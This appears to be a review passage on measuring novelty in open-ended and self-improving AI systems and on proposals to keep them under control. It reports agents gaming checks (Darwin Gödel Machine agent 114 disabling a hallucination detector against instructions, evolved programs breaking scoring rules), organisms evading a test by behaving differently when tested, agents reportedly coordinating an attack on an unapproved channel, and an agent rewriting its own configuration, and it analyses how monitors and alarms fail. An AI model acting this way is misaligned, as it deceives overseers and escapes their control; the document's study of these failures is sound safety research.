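The researchers write that they compared Claude's analyses with human assessments, but they don't report the results. They do report internal checks. After tagging a log, Claude goes through it again to confirm, correct or reject each tag. This should remove invented quotations and wrong dates, but it is much less likely to correct a misunderstanding of what counts as altruism, because the same model would probably misunderstand it again. Averaging five novelty scores cuts random variation by a little over half but does not reduce any consistent bias.

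Long chains are sensitive to errors. If 99% of links are correct and errors are independent, a chain of 175 links has a 17% chance of containing no error. A false link can also join two unrelated chains, so picking the longest chain tends to select for these errors. The average number of ancestors per text would be less sensitive to them.

Some of the group results follow partly from the method. On average, 40.6% of the agents in a community read a given text from that community, compared with 6.0% of outsiders. This gap is weaker evidence of shared group knowledge than it looks, because the researchers defined communities by how much agents interacted and gave exchanges of texts some of the highest weights. Agents who meet often also pass through the same squares and read the same texts there.

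The tags also bring back the problem that the AI reader was supposed to solve, because Claude mostly sorts behaviour into categories that people chose. The researchers drew up the list after looking at early runs and then fixed it. The exception is a tag called "unexpected", which allows a plain-language description. A new kind of behaviour would have to show up there, so it is the most useful tag for detecting runaway novelty, but the paper doesn't report how well it works.

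Researchers could test all of this with fairly little effort. Two people could score a few hundred texts without seeing Claude's scores, which would show how often Claude agrees with people and how often people agree with each other. The researchers could also plant texts whose correct scores they already know, such as a reworded old text, a paragraph of random letters, and a copy of a text from 2,000 steps earlier. If Claude gave the reworded text a 4, they would need to correct the novelty figures before using them to compare conditions.

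## Runs that went beyond what their operators intended

Charles Ofria, one of the developers of Avida, studied how digital organisms cope with very high mutation rates. They can become robust, so that mutations do less harm, or they can perform more of the tasks that earn extra processor time, which lets them copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he set up a test to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how they got past it.

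### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system removed it. This should have stopped replication rates from improving. They stayed constant at first but later began to rise.

Ofria eventually found that the organisms had evolved to react to the test environment. They stopped copying themselves there, so the test didn't detect that they copied themselves faster than before in the main population. He then made the test environment resemble the normal one. This helped, but organisms whose behaviour varied could still pass by luck, and replication rates kept rising. He stopped the rise only by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.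 The episode comes close to runaway novelty, because the organisms evolved a second way past the test after Ofria had closed the first.

Ofria discovered the problem from the replication rate in the main population. The test couldn't reveal it, because every organism that passed looked slow enough. Lehman and colleagues don't say how many generations went by before Ofria noticed. But the adaptation must already have been fairly common, because the population's rate could rise visibly only after the faster organisms had multiplied.

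A novelty measure would probably not have exposed the test's failure. Ofria expected the organisms to keep evolving robustness, so he would have expected new, persistent genotypes whether or not the test worked. A positive novelty score from MODES, or new activity above a neutral shadow, would have looked like success. The replication rate was informative because he had made a definite prediction about it.

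MODES might even have shown evolution at a standstill if a researcher had looked for informative sites by measuring fitness in Ofria's original test environment. The organisms that had adapted to that environment did not reproduce there, so their fitness was already zero and no edit could lower it. With no informative sites, they would all have counted as one component, like the random strings without selection. As they took over, measured novelty and complexity would have dropped towards zero. A careful researcher would have investigated the drop, but might well have looked first for a bug in MODES.

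### How researchers noticed other surprises

Lehman and colleagues collected many similar stories. The table gives seven of them.

| Run | What the researchers wanted | What they got | What revealed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual creatures | High jumps | Tall bodies that somersaulted without jumping | Scores nearly ten times higher than before; then watching the creatures |
| Aircraft braking | Software that stops a landing plane smoothly | Software that exploited an error in the simulated forces | Near-perfect scores almost at once, on a problem that should have been hard |
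| Program repair | Working programs | Broken programs with perfect scores, after one of them interfered with the scoring data | Many perfect scores suddenly appearing after several generations; then reading the programs |
| Robot arm | An arm that turns to reach a target | An arm that reached it by swinging its elbow, because a bug had disabled the main motor | Evolution taking five times as long as before; then watching the arm |
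| Underground mapping | Rock layers that explain recorded echoes | High-scoring layouts that no geologist would accept | An expert looking at the results |
| Sexual reproduction in Avida | Data on how genomes are organised | Some populations with genomes of double length | Reviewers of the submitted paper, who saw two groups in the data |
| Six-legged robot | Ways to walk with damaged legs | A robot that walked on its elbows with its feet in the air | An entry that the team had thought impossible to fill; then watching a video |

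In most of these cases, somebody noticed a number that was much better or worse than expected, but had to look at what had evolved to find out what was wrong. In the mapping project, even the scores looked fine, because the experimenters had hoped for high ones. The doubled genomes were discovered only after the experiments had finished, while the paper was under review.

The six-legged robot is the closest of these cases to detection by a novelty measure. Its algorithm recorded the share of the time that each foot touched the ground, and kept the fastest gait for each combination of the six values. The team assumed that it would find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground, so the one it found was an obvious surprise. The team could spot it because they had chosen the right behaviour to record and had a firm expectation about it. The same chart would not have revealed a somersault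 in which the feet touched the ground for familiar shares of the time.

These stories are a selected sample. Lehman and colleagues asked for them on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing surprising happened, so the collection can't show how often runs go beyond what their operators intended. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprises are common, which is plausible. They note that scientific papers usually leave such incidents out, and suggest surveying researchers to measure how often they happen. A survey would still miss the surprises that nobody noticed. Those may differ from the ones in the table, so the sample probably makes detection look easier than it is.

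### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In the 2000s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, an AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. In practice, such proofs are impossible for nearly all changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proofs with tests. Its system, the DGM, evolves coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and the Python code that gives it instructions and tools. Only the code evolves, while the model stays the same.

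A run starts with one simple agent that can execute commands and edit files. The DGM then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few working children are the most likely choices, but every agent has some chance.
2. A fixed procedure uses the records of the parent's attempts at coding tasks to propose one new feature. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a child.
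3. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and in some runs the best agents get a larger set.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Weak agents stay in the archive because their descendants may be strong. In the main run on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents.

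Most of the measures in this reference suit the archive poorly because no agent ever leaves it. A count of distinct agents rises whenever a new one joins, regardless of what the new one can do. Average age would mostly reflect how long the archive had existed. A persistence filter is more suitable, but it would have to test whether an agent still had recent descendants rather than whether it was still in the archive.

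The reported gains come from 2025 experiments with models of that time. After 80 iterations over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks in the test set, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without self-modification or without the archive did worse.

Some of the improvement on the tasks used during a run comes from selecting the agent with the highest score, which may have been partly luck. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided evolution but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. The SWE-bench figure may be somewhat high for the same reason. But most of the gain appears to be real, because the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution.

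### High scores that missed the purpose

Two kinds of unwanted behaviour appeared in the DGM. In the first, the agents' model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a successful test it had not run. The text became part of the record the agent worked from, so the agent went on as if its code had passed.

Sakana AI, which developed the DGM with researchers at the University of British Columbia, presents this in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, as a case of the system hacking its reward. That description is questionable because the benchmark checked the code separately, so a made-up result could not raise the agent's score directly and probably lowered it by hiding mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe the behavior as a hallucination that tends to occur when the model's input is very long.

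The second behaviour fits the description much better. Zhang and colleagues tested in a separate experiment whether the DGM could fix the hallucinations. Each agent attempted three tasks and received up to two points per task, one if a detector found no made-up tool use and a second if the agent had also actually used its tools every time. The final score was the average across tasks.

In a run of 150 iterations, Agent 96 scored 1.67 by legitimately reducing hallucination. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 but still hallucinated. Its latest change had made the hallucination detector ineffective by altering code that the detector relied on, which the instructions forbade. The researchers had hidden the detector's own code from the agents, and they found that this made such cheating less frequent but did not prevent it.

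Agent 114 went outside its intended scope, because the change broke an explicit instruction. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in any of the agents, and nothing suggests the change was more than a shortcut to a higher score.

### What the record of ancestors made traceable

The DGM's archive contains each agent's code, its parent and the change between the two. Only two changes led from the first agent to agent 114, so a researcher could read both and find the one responsible. Sakana AI says this record let the team catch such behaviour quickly. Neither the company nor the paper reports when the behaviour was caught, so it is unclear whether anyone noticed during the run or only afterwards.

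Researchers can use the record to explain a suspicious result, but only after they notice it. In this case, a perfect score after only two changes was an obvious reason to look. If the same trick had raised an agent's score from 1.0 to 1.33, it might have passed for ordinary progress. Researchers could realistically read every change in a run of 150 agents, but not in a run of a million. Avida can record ancestry too, but its mutations are random edits to machine-like code, which are usually much harder to interpret than a change a language model wrote to add a feature.

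Novelty would have been a poor guide here too, because nearly every child in the DGM has new code and agent 114 would not have stood out. Measures based on persistence could even be misleading. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a single cheating program with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread its strategy through the whole population. A persistence filter would then count the cheat as one of the run's most successful innovations.

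### Successors in 2026

Newer systems let agents change more of the process. The DGM's procedure for proposing features is fixed and designed for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the code that agents can rewrite. Their system improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a result they consider comparable to the original DGM's. It also improved at tasks other than coding, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, where its score rose from 0% to 71%. The researchers acknowledge that the starting score is misleading, because the first agent's only failure was not giving its answers in the required format.

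*Hyperagents* reports that its experiments used isolated environments and human oversight. In the main experiments, the agents could not change how the system scored them or chose parents, though a preliminary experiment let the system modify the choice of parents. The restriction on scoring matters because an agent that can rewrite its own scoring has a much easier route to a perfect score than agent 114 had. The paper also states that its results, which come from fixed sets of tasks, do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

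Other successors change how the system uses its records. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the success of its whole branch of descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents a system that compares several agents' attempts at the same task before making a change, whereas earlier systems typically used one agent's latest failure. This may produce better changes, but it would also make them harder to trace, because an investigator would have to read the records of several agents, possibly from separate branches, to find out where an idea came from.

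Cheating on the score remains a practical problem in related systems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studies people who use AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs with a language model, and calls such cheating a frequent failure. An AI reviewer looked for loopholes before each run and found many of the common ones, but new ones still often emerged during evolution. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models improve the code around an agent, the researchers focused on three kinds of cheating, including evasion of a safeguard they had added against one of the other kinds.

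*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) gives an unusually specific account of how researchers noticed that evolved programs were breaking the rules. The researchers wanted programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in a limited memory. Two evolved programs kept everything, and the scoring code did not check the limit. The researchers discovered this when they added a probe that showed what the programs had kept. They repaired the scoring code and the programs, then reran the tests. Later, in a longer run, the program from iteration 1,264 would have looked like progress on a plot of scores, but it had broken a different rule that nothing enforced. The researchers discarded its score and reported the program from iteration 1,073 instead.

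In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were not an evolving population. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved.

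## Proposals for keeping open-ended AI safe

In most of these cases, researchers repaired a test or a scoring program after something had got past it. Safety researchers have proposed ways to keep open-ended systems under control from the start. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) suggests comparing many runs of a system to see how predictable it is. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) recommends that operators evaluate a system for as long as it runs and limit how much novelty it produces. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) proposes controlling which AI systems can reproduce. Only *Position* recommends measuring novelty as a safeguard during a run, and none of the papers' main recommendations uses evolutionary activity statistics.

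### Why control and creativity pull apart

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective (what a designer wants), the explicit incentives (what the search rewards) and the agent incentives (what the resulting agents pursue). The ideal objective includes safety, since a designer who wants useful robots also wants them not to hurt anyone.

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive usually translates the ideal objective directly. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more of a guess about what will lead to good results. A designer who hopes for general intelligence might build a world that rewards only survival and reproduction, because those incentives led to intelligence on Earth. But they don't reward intelligence directly, so the designer has little influence over what kind appears,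 if any does.

The agents can also come to pursue something other than what the search rewards. Human hunger evolved because eating helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but hunger contributes to obesity where food is plentiful.

A designer can get more control by rewarding exactly the desired result, but this discourages the unexpected discoveries that are the reason for using an open-ended search. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including findings that help people build weapons. In the other, a central agency assigns the topics and restricts what scientists share, and these controls probably slow progress a lot.

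They also argue that a gap between incentives can be good. Humans use reason, which evolved because it helped them reproduce, to pursue justice, art and even birth control. A society devoted only to reproduction would lose most of what people value. This shows that agents can depart from their explicit incentives with good results, but it is only one case, and the people judging the results are products of the same process.

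### Testing how predictable a search is

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing how much control is possible by running a search for a fixed time, copying its state, and continuing each copy with different random numbers. Any differences between the copies must come from chance events after the split. They also suggest varying the settings widely to find any that reliably steer the outcome.

A more ambitious experiment would train a controller that receives an exact description of the desired outcome and learns which explicit incentives produce it. This would test whether steering is possible when the designer can state the goal perfectly. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment would not solve the problem of stating the goal.

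These experiments measure differences between runs rather than novelty within one run. Similar outcomes aren't necessarily safe, because every copy might find the same loophole. An operator would learn more by counting how many copies leave the intended scope. If none of 20 copies does, the chance that the next one will could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 copies, each as long as the run the operator wants to predict. This would take a great deal of computation for a system like Enhanced POET, and it would be impossible for a system that interacts with the outside world, which nobody can copy.

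Another suggestion, a benchmark for "selective discovery", comes closer to detecting runaway novelty. The researcher gives the search lists of desirable and forbidden categories, and the search must find good solutions in the desirable ones without ever finding one in the forbidden ones. In a simpler version, a robot must try as many new behaviours as possible without ever crashing into a wall.

Forbidding bad behaviours is hard because the search has to detect them before trying them. It also protects only against the kinds of behaviour that someone has thought to forbid. The team with the six-legged robot could have forbidden it from walking without using its feet, but they had thought this was impossible.

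### A condition for failed certification

Sheth and colleagues argue that testing a system once, at launch, says too little about what it will produce later. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which requires novelty and learnability. Let $M_t$ stand for the observer's predictions after seeing the first $t$ artifacts, and let $h(A_{t'})\ge 0$ be the harm that a later artifact causes. The estimated risk is

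$$R_t(A_{t'})=\mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'})\mid M_t]$$

An artifact is acceptably safe if its risk is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails if

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon\ \text{ and }\ R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon$$

In words, what the observer knows at time $t$ makes one future artifact look acceptable, but a still later one look too risky.

Suppose a system writes programs. A program that deletes a user's files causes a harm of 1, any other program causes none, and $\epsilon$ is 0.02. After 100 programs, the observer estimates a 1% chance that program 101 will delete files and a 5% chance that program 500 will. The risks are therefore 0.01 and 0.05. Certification fails because the risk from program 500 exceeds $\epsilon$, even though program 101 would pass on its own.

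The formula has a serious gap. Both estimates come from the observer at time 100, so it detects only dangers the observer already expects. If the observer wrongly puts the risk of program 500 at 0.01, the condition registers no failure, even if that program deletes everything. Detecting surprises would require comparing old estimates with newer ones. For example, if the observer estimated the risk of program 500 at 0.01 after 100 programs but at 0.30 after 499, the early certificate was misleading.

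The threshold also applies to each artifact separately. A series of 300 programs, each with a 1% risk of deleting files, would pass at every step. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one deletes files is about 95%. Certifying a whole series also requires a limit on total risk.

### Unpredictable systems are not always dangerous

Sheth and colleagues call open-ended systems intrinsically unpredictable. They infer from the novelty condition that an observer whose knowledge stops at time $t$ will always give some later artifact a lower probability on average. This assumes that a higher loss means a lower probability, which is true of any single prediction under common losses but can fail for averages. Suppose an observer gives one artifact a probability of 0.5 in every run, and another a probability of 0.99 in six runs out of ten and 0.001 in the other four. The second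 has a higher average loss (2.77 against 0.69, using natural logarithms) but also a higher average probability (0.59 against 0.50). This error matters little because a higher loss already means worse prediction.

The larger problem is that being unpredictable does not make a system dangerous. The string of 100 bits that drifts at random becomes very hard to predict but does no harm by itself, while a program that deletes the same important file every day is both predictable and harmful. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a failure of alignment (agreement with human values). Showing such a failure also requires a standard for those values, and showing harm likewise requires a standard for what counts as harm.

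Unpredictability makes the observer's risk estimate less informative. The less an observer knows about a future artifact, the closer the estimate gets to the average harm of all the programs the system might plausibly produce. If 3% of those programs would delete files, the estimate approaches 0.03, which is above the threshold in the example. An operator who runs the programs on a computer with no valuable files can bring the estimate close to zero without making the system any more predictable. This supports another of Sheth and colleagues' recommendations, to restrict what a system can do in the real world while oversight methods mature.

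An operator can also keep learning after time $t$. In the running total of coin flips, predictions get worse without limit the further ahead they look, but predictions of the next number do not get worse over time. Frequent evaluation can therefore work where a single certificate at launch would not. It can still miss a sudden change, because learnability concerns average losses.

### Monitoring and novelty budgets

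Sheth and colleagues recommend that lightweight automatic monitors check every artifact and pass suspicious ones to more capable monitors or to people. People could also decide which artifacts the system may build on. The monitors and benchmarks would have to adapt as the system changes. Testers would try to provoke failures in the whole process instead of in one fixed version.

In one incident they cite, an AI agent called OpenClaw reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks. Comparing the file each day with the previous day's copy would have revealed the new instructions within a day, without any measure of novelty.

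To constrain exploration, Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a system within a set distance of behaviours known to be safe. This requires a metric for how much an artifact differs from earlier ones and how close it is to a safety limit. They also propose budgets that cap the novelty or complexity a system can add from one artifact to the next. They don't specify a metric, though they suggest that language models could estimate novelty and risk where no formal measure exists.

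A budget for each step would not prevent large changes over time. The drifting string changes by only one bit per step but eventually loses almost all resemblance to its starting point. The operator could instead limit the system's distance from the last version that people checked, but the system would have to stop at that limit until somebody had time to check again.

Distance also predicts harm poorly. Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine was two changes away from the first agent when it disabled the hallucination detector. A budget small enough to exclude such changes would probably exclude most useful ones too.

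### Controlling reproduction

Müller and colleagues discuss "evolvable AI", AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In ecosystem scenarios, cheating and parasitism evolve even among very simple programs. Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection so that deception brings no advantage.

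*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that control over reproduction would have to be "absolute and complete". It argues that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

For example, suppose a filter removes 99% of ordinary programs but only 50% of a rare type that can evade it. After each round, the survivors multiply back to the original population size. Evaders are 50 times as likely to survive, so if they begin as one program in 10,000, they make up about 0.5% of the population after one round, 20% after two and 93% after three. Ofria's organisms, which stopped copying themselves whenever he tested them, evolved under this kind of selection.

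Müller and colleagues also think AI will be harder to breed safely than animals were, because people select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it escape control. Breeding a cow to give more milk, by comparison, doesn't make it harder to keep in a field.

An operator following this proposal would need to know how many copies of a system exist and who authorised them, even if no copy did anything new. Absolute control is a very demanding standard, though, and probably can't be met for models that anyone can already download.

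### Whether AI is still domesticated

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks evolution of this kind is further away than Müller and colleagues suggest. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that AI selection still resembles domestication. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine chose the benchmarks that determined which agents had offspring, and none of the agents reproduced outside the experiment. He thinks the comparison holds even with many developers and users who have different aims, because thousands of farmers domesticated crops without a central plan. He adds that decades of selection for better chess programs have not made them harder to control.

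Boudry condensed these arguments into a letter to *PNAS*, which had published the original paper. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has a 90% chance of missing the failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. They concede that this copying did not result from evolution, but say it makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible.

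Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged by outward traits, without knowing any genetics. This is true, but a rare fault in one dog affects few people, whereas millions of people may use the same AI system.

Boudry is probably right that humans still direct most AI selection. But this is less reassuring than he suggests, because selection favours whatever scores well on the breeder's test. Agent 114 got its perfect score under criteria that people chose, and it needed no desire for dominance or survival to do so. Chess programs are a weak comparison because they cannot change how anyone judges the game.

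The disagreement about policy is smaller. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects that any that escaped would be hard to eradicate, but he thinks defenders would keep them in check, as they do with computer viruses.

What this exchange lacks is a way for an operator to tell when breeding is turning into uncontrolled evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a system for five properties:

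- It can create copies or new instances of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It has a way to produce variation, such as rewriting its own code.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark or market success.
- It has access to an environment, such as a web browser or cloud computers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably has all five, even though people set its benchmarks, so the list identifies which systems can evolve but not who controls them. Rana and Singh's conditions for release address control more directly, though they are rules rather than numerical thresholds. They would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers to be able to revoke any variant.

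They also propose that developers of high-impact agents record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and model variants. A similar record made it possible to trace agent 114's change, and the MODES persistence filter also requires ancestry data. Records kept for a safety audit could therefore also show which innovations last.

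## Whether these measures could warn an operator

The ancestry records that Rana and Singh want developers to keep would let an operator calculate which innovations last, but it is unclear whether the result would be a useful warning. No published account seems to describe anyone using activity statistics, MODES or an AI model's novelty score to trigger a safety review or stop a run, so the evidence has to come from how the measures work and from alarms in other fields.

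The nearest case to an operator warning is the art-generating agent described in *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025). The agent invents ideas for paintings, compares each new idea and image with the most similar earlier ones, and uses the resulting novelty score to regulate its own behaviour. The score helps keep the art varied, but it doesn't alert anyone.

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes how the US defence research agency DARPA has tested novelty alarms in its SAIL-ON programme. Agents play a tournament that changes partway through, for example from the tenth of 40 games. Each agent must signal when it is confident that something has changed, and the organisers score whether it does so and how quickly. They keep the method that generates the changes secret. These alarms detect changes in an agent's surroundings rather than new abilities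 in the agent, but researchers could test an evolving system in the same way. They could insert a variant with a known unwanted ability at a secret moment and record how long the alarm takes to respond. Nobody appears to have done this with MODES or the activity statistics.

### How late the count arrives

Suppose a system produces one generation every ten minutes and uses a MODES persistence filter of 1,000 generations. The filter takes 10,000 minutes, or about a week, to confirm that a new genotype still has descendants, and only then does the genotype enter the metrics. More frequent readings don't shorten this delay, because each one has to wait for its own 1,000 generations. The delay can be even longer for a genotype that dies out and later evolves again, which, as Dolson and colleagues point out, counts only from the time it persists.

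An alarm that takes a week may come too late, since the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so over several days. A variant that causes harm once and leaves no descendants would never be counted.

Channon's repaired test for Geb has a similar delay, since even the most useful gene needs at least 30 recordings to register as new.

A filter of 100 generations would cut the delay in the example to about 17 hours, but more lineages would then pass by luck. Epidemiologists faced the same trade-off with the virus that causes COVID-19, another evolving population. *Phylogenomic early warning signals for SARS-CoV-2 epidemic waves* (Drake, Boyd and colleagues, 2024) used the growth rates of branches in the virus's family tree to look for early signs of seven waves in the UK. One of the best indicators gave a warning 5.4 days before the start of a wave on average, but the timing ranged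 from 20 days early to 7 days late, and the indicator produced eight false alarms. Accepting more false alarms often allowed earlier warnings.

These results are useful but probably optimistic. Drake and colleagues picked the indicator from about 1.4 million combinations of settings after seeing how each performed on the same seven waves, so it might do worse on a new one. But they timed the warnings against the turning point in hospital admissions, which is visible only in hindsight, and even the late warnings came before admissions had risen much.

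### Why early data cannot show whether a run will level off

An operator might hope to learn early on whether a run will keep producing new types. To illustrate the difficulty, here are two possible curves for the total number of new types after $t$ steps:

$$f(t)=0.1t,\qquad g(t)=100\left(1-e^{-t/1000}\right)$$

The first grows forever and the second never exceeds 100. At step 200 their values are 20 and 18.1, which are easy to confuse, but by step 1,000 they are 100 and 63.2.

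The operator does not know the slope of the straight line in advance, which makes the bend in $g$ harder to detect than this comparison suggests. A line with a slope of 0.093 stays within half a type of $g$ for the first 200 steps. Suppose the operator takes a reading every ten steps, and chance shifts each reading by about two types in either direction. A standard statistical test at the 5% level would then have less than a 10% chance of detecting the bend, which is not much higher than its 5% chance of a false alarm when the true curve is straight.

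By step 1,000 the bend in $g$ is easy to detect, since even the best-fitting straight line misses the final value by about seven types. But by then the rate at which new types appear has already fallen by 63%, so the evidence that a run is levelling off comes after much of the levelling off has happened.

No amount of data from $f$ can rule out a ceiling either. A curve that levels off at 10,000 types could be at 99.5 after 1,000 steps, when $f$ is at 100. This is an ordinary statistical problem that would exist even without the undecidability theorem.

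### New types are not always dangerous types

An operator could not tell whether a run is dangerous even from a perfect forecast of its novelty. A system that writes scripts to tidy up files might produce 40 kinds of script on its first day and nothing new afterwards, but the 23rd kind deletes backups. Another system might compose melodies on a computer with no network connection and invent a new kind every hour for as long as it runs. An alarm for sustained novelty would miss the dangerous scripts and go off for the harmless melodies.

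Experiments with AI agents have produced something like the first case. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studied agents that learn from a memory of their own past tasks, which were all harmless. Every 20 steps, the researchers measured how often attacks on the agents' safety succeeded. The success rate rose sharply and then levelled off, and no agent recovered its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further. An operator who checked only whether the curve had flattened could have mistaken the plateau for a sign of safety.

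The overall size of a change is also a poor guide to its danger. *SEABench* (2026) compared the written reasoning of agents that had modified themselves with that of agents that had not. Most kinds of reasoning were about the same, but the difference was 2.5 times as large for reasoning about safety as for reasoning in general. The share of records in which an agent overrode a safety boundary rose from 20.8% to 39.2%. An average over all the reasoning would have hidden much of this.

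*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, reports a similar problem inside the models. A threshold on how far a model's internal representations had moved detected no change, even though the model's abilities had shifted. The direction of the movement was more informative than the distance, though the guide presents this as a pattern in one family of runs, not a general law.

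The emergence problem adds to the difficulty, because a dangerous new kind may not belong to any category that the operator decided to count.

### Most alarms would be false

Dangerous variants are probably rare, which makes even a good alarm unreliable. As an illustration, suppose that one saved version of a system in 1,000 is dangerous. An alarm detects 90% of the dangerous versions and also goes off for 5% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 versions, the results would be as follows:

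| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8%, are real. An operator who stopped the run at every alarm would stop it about 56 times for each dangerous version found, and would probably start to ignore the alarm long before the 56th stop. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

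The assumed figures may also be generous, since nobody has measured how often a change in novelty coincides with a dangerous ability.

### Scores that the search tries to raise

A score is a particularly poor alarm if the search maximises it. POET, for example, favours courses that differ from earlier ones, so its operator expects high novelty and learns little from it. A search may also raise a score in ways unrelated to its purpose, as agent 114 did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The operator should therefore keep the alarm's measure out of the search.

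*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) shows that a training score can be misleading. Kakati trained encoders, networks that turn images into lists of numbers, on artificial images with three known properties, and separately tested how accurately these properties could be read from each encoder's output. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, accuracy rose, then fell abruptly and stayed below its peak. The loss, the score that training is designed to reduce, kept improving throughout.

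Kakati tracked the loss and ten other signals that need no knowledge of the properties. Eight of the eleven looked better in the declining runs than in the runs without a decline. When standard methods for detecting sudden changes were applied to the signals, even the best combinations of signal and method, chosen in hindsight, raised an alarm within ten training rounds of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases.

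Most of these signals were not part of the training goal, so a good alarm signal must not only be independent of the search but also respond to what the operator cares about. One signal flagged most declines on time because Kakati had mistakenly given it information about the image properties that a real run would not provide. Even with that information, it registered the declines as improvements, so an alarm based on such a signal would have to react to sudden changes in either direction.

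Kakati's study was small, covered one kind of image and tried only three detection methods, so better methods may exist. But it checked alarms against a problem whose timing was known, which studies of novelty measures have not done.

### Choosing which variants to test

These measures are much more useful if an alarm leads to a test instead of a halt. In the example of 100,000 versions, 1.8% of the flagged versions are dangerous, which is 18 times the rate among all versions. If a capability test takes ten minutes, a false alarm wastes only ten minutes of computing. With 100 machines, testing every version takes about a week, while testing only the flagged ones takes eight and a half hours and still finds 90 of the 100 dangerous versions.

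An operator could watch for a sudden change in how fast a lineage grows. CUSUM, a standard method for detecting such changes, adds up small departures from what is normal. Suppose a lineage usually gains about ten members per interval. The operator subtracts 11 from each interval's gain and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero whenever it would turn negative. An alarm goes off when the total exceeds 10. If the lineage gains 10, 11, 15, 16 and 17 members, the totals are 0, 0, 4, 9 and 15, so the alarm goes off at the fifth reading. The operator could apply the same method to the number of new types per interval.

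Sudden changes deserve attention because abilities can appear abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a language model's overall loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities jump, since each ability affects a different share of the training data. Testing one ability on every saved version of the model reveals the jump. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applied CUSUM and similar methods to such test results to find when a model begins to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In both cases the researchers had already chosen an ability to measure, so this is good evidence for looking for jumps in test results but only indirect evidence for looking for them in novelty.

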